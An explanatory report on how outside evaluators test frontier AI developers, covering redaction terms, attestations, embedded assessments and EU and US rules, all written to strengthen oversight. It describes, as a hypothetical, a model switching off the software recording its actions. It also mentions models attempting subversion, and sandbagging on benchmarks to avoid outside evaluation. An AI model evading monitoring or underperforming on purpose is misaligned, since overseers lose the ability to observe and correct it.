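Anthropic marked every redaction in the public version, and METR confirmed that there were no unmarked ones. METR found the redactions justified overall, but asked Anthropic to summarise some removed information about how much its models differed in ability, because METR's own conclusions relied on it. Anthropic then added some details and disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing, but did not publish the figure.

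METR applied the same criteria to five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information, and that Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth. METR accepted all five redactions, but said Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

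These criteria apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published information it shared only in private correspondence. A developer can therefore avoid a marked redaction by leaving an awkward fact out of its report from the start.

Anthropic also had power over METR's reviews, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement:

| Review | Anthropic's power | Changes METR made |
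|---|---|---|
| October 2025, first sabotage report | Review before publication, informally understood as a check for confidential information | None to conclusions or tone |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Redaction and a general veto | Reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about the model's training |
| May 2026, section on automated research | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |

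In the two 2026 reviews, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. It could also tell the public at any point that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had vetoed publication, readers could have noticed that the promised review never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto and allow only redactions.

The May review was the hardest test of these terms. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged this evidence inadequate and reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR published the original review alongside an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could still see the mistake.

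Anthropic let this criticism appear, which is evidence that it didn't use the veto to avoid embarrassment. But METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have approved a review that called the risk high.

### OpenAI's attestation for GPT-5

To obtain an attestation for GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions for the company to confirm. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

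The public could not read the full attestation. Lucas Sato, answering questions on the forum LessWrong about METR's report, said the redactions included the checklist's specific language, some of its details, and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The missing language matters because small qualifications can change what a company has promised. METR did publish a summary of OpenAI's later assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including that there was "no known evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results". OpenAI could truthfully say this if it had never looked for such evidence, or if it had evidence that cast doubt on METR's results without directly contradicting them. METR said it had not verified the assurances and had assumed they were true.

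A developer can also give a wrong attestation in good faith. Anthropic completed a similar checklist in 2025 and allowed METR to publish the questions but not the answers. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

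An evaluator that has to rely on a developer's attestation should ask who checked each statement and how. The contract should let the evaluator publish the attestation's exact wording and require the developer to correct any statement that later proves false.

### One finding under three contracts

Suppose an evaluator tests a helpful-only version of an unreleased model and drafts a report with four statements:

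1. In 12 of 40 runs, the model switched off the software that was recording its actions.
2. It did this with a particular command, which the report gives in full.
3. The developer's records show three similar cases during its own staff's use of the model.
4. The developer can't rely on its monitoring to catch misconduct by this model.

Under a contract that requires full approval, the developer offers to approve the report if the evaluator removes the figures and writes that the model "occasionally interfered with monitoring". The measured rate was 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so "occasionally" understates it. If the evaluator accepts, readers get a vague and reassuring sentence. If it refuses, it can't publish the report, and readers may never learn that the evaluation took place. Waiting for the launch doesn't help under terms like OpenAI's, because the helpful-only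 version remains unreleased.

A second contract lets the developer remove only trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, and non-public information about its internal operations. The developer deletes the command and the three internal cases, but has to leave the rate and the conclusion. Readers now learn about the problem, but the developer can respond that artificial tests exaggerate such behaviour, and the evaluator can't reply that it also happened in real use.

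A third contract allows the same redactions but gives the evaluator a right to comment on them. The evaluator marks both gaps. It agrees that the command would help an attacker, but says the developer should have published the other passage because it contains evidence that strengthens the evaluator's conclusion. The developer will then find it much harder to dismiss the finding as a product of the test.

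| Statement | Full approval | Listed redactions only | Redactions with a right to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 runs | Developer decides | Published | Published |
| The command | Developer decides | Removed | Removed, with the gap marked and explained |
| Three internal cases | Developer decides | Removed | Removed, but readers learn that the passage supports the conclusion |
| Monitoring is unreliable | Developer decides | Published | Published |

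If the evaluator has the right to comment on redactions, readers have to trust its description of evidence they can't see, and a careless comment could reveal the redacted information. The contract should therefore specify what the evaluator may say about each redaction: its category, whether the evaluator agrees with it, and whether the missing text would strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

The developer could also interpret a category too broadly, for example by claiming that publishing the figure of 12 in 40 would encourage attackers. The two sides could name an outside lawyer or security expert in advance to settle such disputes within a few days. If a developer insists on full approval, the evaluator should at least ask for a deadline after which silence counts as consent. It should also ask for the right to tell the public that the work is under way, which METR had with Anthropic.

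## Placing evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. He argued that outsiders need to work inside a developer to verify that it follows its own safety policies. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a matching pledge on 12 September, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

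Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", which is vague because employees don't all have the same access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, take it to mean the access given to staff who assess similar risks or to senior alignment researchers. An evaluator with this access can use internal systems, read internal documents and talk to staff, usually in the developer's own offices.

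### What an embedded evaluator can check

An outside tester learns how a model behaves in the tester's own environment. But developers also use their most capable models internally, as agents that write code and run experiments on company systems. The danger these agents pose depends partly on what they are permitted to do and whether anyone would notice misconduct, and an outside tester can't observe either.

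Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start with how internal agents are monitored, the security controls that restrict them, and the alignment of the models from training onwards. An evaluator needs to be inside the developer to measure how well the monitoring works. Suppose a developer's monitoring software covers 90 per cent of what its agents do and flags 80 per cent of the harmful actions it covers, and staff respond properly to half of those flags. The developer deals with 36 per cent of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). An outside evaluator with a copy of the software could measure the 80 per cent. To find the other two figures, it would need to see which systems the software covers and what staff did about past alerts.

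An embedded evaluator can also try to get an agent to bypass a restriction on the developer's real systems, where a forgotten permission may let the agent get around a rule that seems sound as written. The evaluator can assess alignment by comparing checkpoints and reading training records to find out when a bad behaviour began and whether training rewarded it.

An evaluator inside the developer can follow up on an unexpected remark or record, while a remote evaluator has to know what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

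Working on site also addresses part of the developers' security objection, because evaluators can examine sensitive material without taking copies away. However, they are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them and keeping them physically apart from unrelated work. Each of these precautions makes evaluators less likely to discover such secrets by chance, but also less likely to make useful chance discoveries.

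### The first trials

METR did the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out two projects at OpenAI that summer.

A pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system ran from 21 July to 11 August. Two external organisations each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

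OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. By then, OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

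The other assessment was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher took part. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

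These trials showed that a developer can let outsiders into its systems without stopping its own work. But the evaluators in the Hugging Face case still had too little time and access, the same problems that outside testers face.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the missing text.

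This was a real concession, since Anthropic had held a general veto over METR's reviews earlier in the year. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets.

CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the same three categories as material that Anthropic may ask METR to remove from its reports. Both accounts can be true, because METR's staff might see such material by accident.

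Keeping the architecture secret protects one of Anthropic's most valuable assets, but it could weaken an assessment. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors would learn less from its chain of thought. METR might then have to accept an attestation about the design instead of checking the design itself.

Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It also plans three tiers of access for its evaluators:

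1. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
3. Evaluators in the highest tier have access close to an employee's, with similar rights to publish.

So far only METR has reached the highest tier. SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After that review, Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier still work under a veto, so a report by an Anthropic evaluator should state the evaluator's tier.

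An arrangement like METR's strains the supply of qualified staff more than the budget. At the $100 an hour assumed in the worked budget, six people working 2,000 hours each would cost $1.2 million a year. METR could easily pay that from donations, but it would have trouble finding six more people for each of the other developers.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

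Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The team will examine:

- whether training gives models a reason to attempt subversion
- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models
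- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

The answer to the last question affects how much weight the answer to the third deserves. Suppose a model attempts subversion three times during internal use. The chance that monitors miss all three attempts is 0.1 per cent if they detect 90 per cent of such attempts, but about 73 per cent (0.9³) if they detect only 10 per cent. In the second case, a clean record would be very weak evidence that the model had not attempted subversion.

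OpenAI has limited Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but may speak only to those OpenAI has authorised.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, Apollo can report that a monitor was switched off for a week if an engineer mentions it and the logs confirm it. If the logs don't settle the matter, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation. The rule keeps rumours out of the report,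 but it can also keep out true claims about events that left no written record.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour after training. Starting in early December, Transluce will study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

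Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If one of them deceived its users and the released models didn't, the public report would leave out the deception. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and it can hold the company's managers to account for problems the public doesn't see. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

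METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but hadn't settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

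Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs and correct undesired behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. This work may well make the models safer, but it resembles consulting more than independent evaluation. Goodfire would be badly placed to judge a model it had helped to repair.

The table compares the terms. A dash means that the announcements and press accounts described above don't specify a term for that arrangement.

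| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Access | Scope | Redaction | Right to comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | 1 each; three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff | Monitoring of agents | OpenAI could redact the public summary | Could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6; ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Risks, incidents and practices | Narrow categories only | Can publicly question redactions |
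| Apollo at OpenAI | 6; four months | Selected models, checkpoints and data; authorised staff | Subversion | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | –; six weeks | A handful of models; selected tests and transcripts | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Can say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
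| METR at OpenAI | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in that run | Confidential information | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Internals of models in training | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Confidential information | – |

### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Transluce, one of OpenAI's own partners, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which is the strongest evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge. Von Arx points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. thezvi adds that none of the agreements covers checking whether a company follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators.

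Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI approves individual members of some of the teams and gives each organisation different terms. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are legitimate grounds, but a developer could stretch them to exclude a critic. An evaluator can discourage this by reserving the right to publish how many people the developer rejected and the reasons it gave.

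OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors can use some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. They can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio.

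Confidentiality is a serious concern when evaluators might later work for a rival. A narrow assignment also has advantages, because Apollo's six people are more likely to answer four related questions well than to find everything that might be wrong at OpenAI. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms differ from Altman's promise, because Anthropic had no standards to follow when it gave METR much broader access a month earlier.

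OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge. For now, they give outside evaluators unusually good access, but calling that access employee-like would be misleading.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The article may refer to limits Apollo had already described in November, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI changed the terms after signing. If Apollo can't answer one of its four questions, it has the right to say so in its report and explain why.

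### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the four agreements. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

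OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

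The public can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't described what the researchers did, and the two men's accounts rest largely on what they say OpenAI told them orally. OpenAI may have had good grounds and explained them badly, or it may have used a real but minor violation as a pretext.

Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. An engineer who knows about a problem now has to consider whether telling an evaluator could get them fired. Under Apollo's agreement, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches the team and isn't on the approved list. This protects secrets, but it may also lead employees who know something embarrassing to keep quiet.

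In their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three researchers urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The company could show that it agrees by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. METR proposed in October that developers should also allow private interviews with staff.

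### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares its agreement with banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues that this comparison weakens Anthropic's case. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

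A rough calculation supports his claim. Six evaluators who each spent 40 hours a week reading transcripts of what a company's agents had done, at half an hour per transcript, would read 480 a week. If the agents made 100,000 runs a week, the evaluators would see fewer than one in 200. Even if they read a random sample and found no misconduct, they could conclude only, by the rule of three, that misconduct occurs in less than about 0.6 per cent of runs, or some 600 runs a week.

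AI models can search far more transcripts than the evaluators can, but Greenblatt's experience shows how unreliable their analysis can be. The evaluators would do better to concentrate on the agents with the most dangerous permissions and on a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. They could also mix harmful transcripts in with ordinary ones to see whether the company's monitors catch them. Six people can do a great deal of such work. Krell's objection defeats only a report that claims to cover the whole company, and METR can avoid making that claim by stating which teams, systems and periods it examined.

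The comparison with banks is also weak because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, so it may have to think about whether that agreement will be renewed when it writes a critical report. Anthropic can reduce this concern by committing to a long fixed term and adding evaluators as its models become more capable, which is also the test Krell proposes.

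### Working alongside the people under assessment

Embedded evaluators face a risk to their independence that remote testers largely avoid. After several months in the same office, they may come to like the developer's staff and accept their explanations too readily. They will also learn how hard the staff's work is, which makes their judgement better informed but perhaps more forgiving. Bank regulators limit this problem by rotating their examiners, though they lose some of what each examiner has learned. An evaluation team of only six could replace two members every four months, so that nobody stayed longer than a year.

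Close cooperation can also keep findings out of the public record, even when nothing is redacted. Suppose an evaluator notices that agents can switch off a monitor and tells an engineer, who fixes the fault within two days. Nobody has acted badly, but the evaluator may leave the fault out of its report because it no longer exists. Readers never learn that the monitor had failed or how long the fault had gone unnoticed. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors already ask for time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a flaw an attacker could use, as long as the report still describes the flaw after it is fixed.

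Charnock and colleagues propose several safeguards. The evaluator should get any information it requests unless the developer gives it a specific reason for refusing. The evaluator should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, keep control of the text, and state whether any redactions are material to its conclusions. A fixed schedule makes a missing report easy to notice and makes it harder for a developer to postpone bad news until after a launch.

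Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessments that have no fixed end date, with extra investigations after serious incidents. This would remove the pressure of a short testing window and let the evaluator check whether fixes worked, which METR and Redwood had not done when they published their summary. However, it would also increase the time evaluators spend with the developer's staff. If a developer can't yet accept a continuous assessment, they would allow periodic reviews of flexible length as a temporary measure.

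For security, they suggest cooling-off periods, which restrict where an evaluator's staff may work after an assessment. OpenAI's procedures include such periods. A ban on joining a rival protects the developer's secrets, but protecting the evaluator's independence would also require a ban on joining the developer they have just assessed. The agreement should state which moves it forbids and for how long.

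Charnock and colleagues also propose making a senior employee formally responsible for responding to the findings, and having the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Transluce already has a similar right to take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee.

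A board may still side with the managers. In the most serious cases, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take their concerns to a government body. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts do not allow this, so an embedded evaluator should secure a written right to do so before starting work on site.

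## Checking what laws and standards require

An evaluator can negotiate more easily for access, time and the right to publish when a law or standard already requires them. The European Union has the most detailed rules. In the United States, only Illinois has passed a law requiring developers to hire outside auditors, starting in 2028.

| Rule | Who it covers | Legal force and date | Limits it addresses |
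|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act, which the Commission has enforced since August 2026 | Access, time, money, independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Binding from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Access, independence |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state recognition as evaluators | Voluntary, with recognition due by 2028 | Independence |
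| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Binding, with registration by 2029 | None directly |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Participants in a pilot | Voluntary; enacted in May 2026 | Independence |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large developers | A bill before Congress since July 2026 | Independence |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Independence |

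The White House accord provides for an outside auditor, but a company that ignores it breaks no law.

### How far the EU Code binds developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that about 5 to 15 companies had such models.

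The Act itself doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) added that requirement for developers that sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta isn't on the list. It must still obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way.

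When a developer has signed the Code, the Commission concentrates on checking whether it follows the Code (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). This makes enforcement more predictable. However, following the Code creates no legal presumption that a developer has complied with the Act (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

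The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Enforcement began in August 2026 for new models and will begin in August 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect, according to the timetable in IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

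Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Commission demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Experts appointed by the Commission therefore have legal backing when they request access, which METR and Apollo lack. But the fines are for breaches of the Act, so if a developer broke a promise under the Code by giving an evaluator too little time, the Commission would probably have to show that the evaluation fell short of the Act. The broken promise would only be evidence of that.

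### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

A developer that has signed must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The assessment must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each one, both the developer's own staff and qualified outsiders must test the model, with two exceptions.

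The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. The developer must meet three conditions:

1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
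3. It knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model will often qualify for the exception, but a new flagship usually won't. The exception applies to each danger separately, so a model that has improved only at hacking might need an outside evaluator for hacking and not for biology. The second condition is the weak point, because a model that deliberately underperformed on the quick benchmarks could be exempted from the outside evaluation that might have exposed it. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for errors in measurement, but the developer decides the width.

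The second exception applies when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Given the shortage of evaluators, some developers may be able to use this exception legitimately. A call of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length would take eight weeks, about as long as the average gap between a leading developer's releases, so waiting until a model is nearly ready is too late to start looking.

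To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular danger, experience testing models and adequate information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs to see them.

### What the developer must provide

Samwald and colleagues require developers to give outside evaluators the same kinds of resources as their own testing teams. These include access to activations, gradients, raw model outputs, the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. They also include information such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results.

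However, the developer must provide each item on these lists only "as appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. This can be done by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues matched their three access levels to those three standards, but the Code doesn't assign particular methods to any of the standards. An evaluator asking for gradients should therefore explain why it can't properly measure the danger it is studying without them.

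The evaluator must have enough time to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". A developer could defend a shorter period for a simple test that the evaluator had run many times before, since the figure is an example and not a fixed minimum. But a developer that routinely allows much less would need to explain why so many of its evaluations are exceptions. Several of the evaluation periods on record since the Code appeared were far shorter than 20 business days.

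The Code requires the developer to make sure that the evaluator has enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score. The developer must also make sure that staffing is adequate, but may accept the evaluator's word for this. The Code doesn't specify who pays the evaluator's staff.

An independent external evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must be free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. This requirement, like Anthropic's October 2026 test for its own evaluators, doesn't exclude an evaluator that sells the developer other services but doesn't depend on them.

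The developer also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outsider's tests without permission. This rule would have addressed part of the problem with FrontierMath, where OpenAI had most of the questions and answers.

The Commission's AI Office can check much of this, because the developer must send it a report on each model. In the report, the developer describes the access and resources the evaluators received, explains why it chose them and includes any reports they have made available. If no outsider took part, the developer must show which exception applied. The AI Office normally receives the report unredacted. The public receives at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so it may never learn how much time the evaluators had.

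The developer's duties continue after release. Unless the first exception applies, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing the evaluators. If they follow certain rules, it may not retaliate against them for their tests or findings. It normally may not delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it.

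The 30-day limit is useful to anyone negotiating a contract with a signatory, because OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts set no such deadline. But it doesn't clearly cover evaluations before release, and it protects only evaluators the developer has accepted, so a researcher testing the public model from an ordinary account has no safe harbour under this provision.

### Audits and evaluations under American law

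California and New York require developers to assess their risks and publish information about them. The Illinois law goes a significant step further by requiring developers to retain an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

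The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. Only "large frontier developers", those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must be audited, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days to comply.

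McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) is the source for the 90-day rule. It also explains that the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which is different from evaluating a model. If a developer had promised in its published safety framework to test every new model for hacking ability before release, a compliance auditor would look for records of the tests and of what managers did with the results. An evaluator would give the model hacking tasks to find out what it can do. A developer with a dangerous model could therefore pass the audit if its framework set a high threshold for concern, while skipping a test could make a developer fail even if its model was harmless.

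An evaluation and an audit can each reveal problems that the other misses. The evaluator wouldn't normally discover that managers had ignored last year's results, and the auditor might not notice that a poor harness had made this year's model look weak. Reports use the word "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for work that combines both, so a reader should check what the auditor did.

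The Illinois law sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The state can impose civil penalties, but private citizens can't sue under the Act. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. Since the developer has to hire the auditor, an ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't violate the financial independence requirement, though a large separate consulting contract might.

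Under California's SB 813, a state agency will recognise evaluators that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state. Recognition could help buyers choose an evaluator, but it doesn't help evaluators that can't get access to a model.

Under Connecticut's pilot, the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its standards. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it, which may attract more volunteers than an appeal to public spirit would. It also makes a favourable result worth money to the company, so the state needs to watch whether companies all choose the same lenient assessor.

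The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would go furthest, requiring very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. Another federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also provides for assessments twice a year. It would override some state laws and protect assessors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection could encourage assessors to publish unwelcome findings, but it would also shield careless assessors. Neither proposal was law in October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues compared them, so an evaluator can't rely on either in a negotiation.

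### Two voluntary yardsticks

The AEF-1 standard lists minimum operating conditions for an external evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The amount of access required therefore depends on the question being asked. Queries may be sufficient to find out whether a safeguard blocks a known attack, but not to search for a backdoor. The wording is flexible enough to suit any evaluation, but two parties can disagree about whether they have met it. A report that claims to follow AEF-1 should therefore explain how the evaluation met each condition, including those on conflicts of interest.

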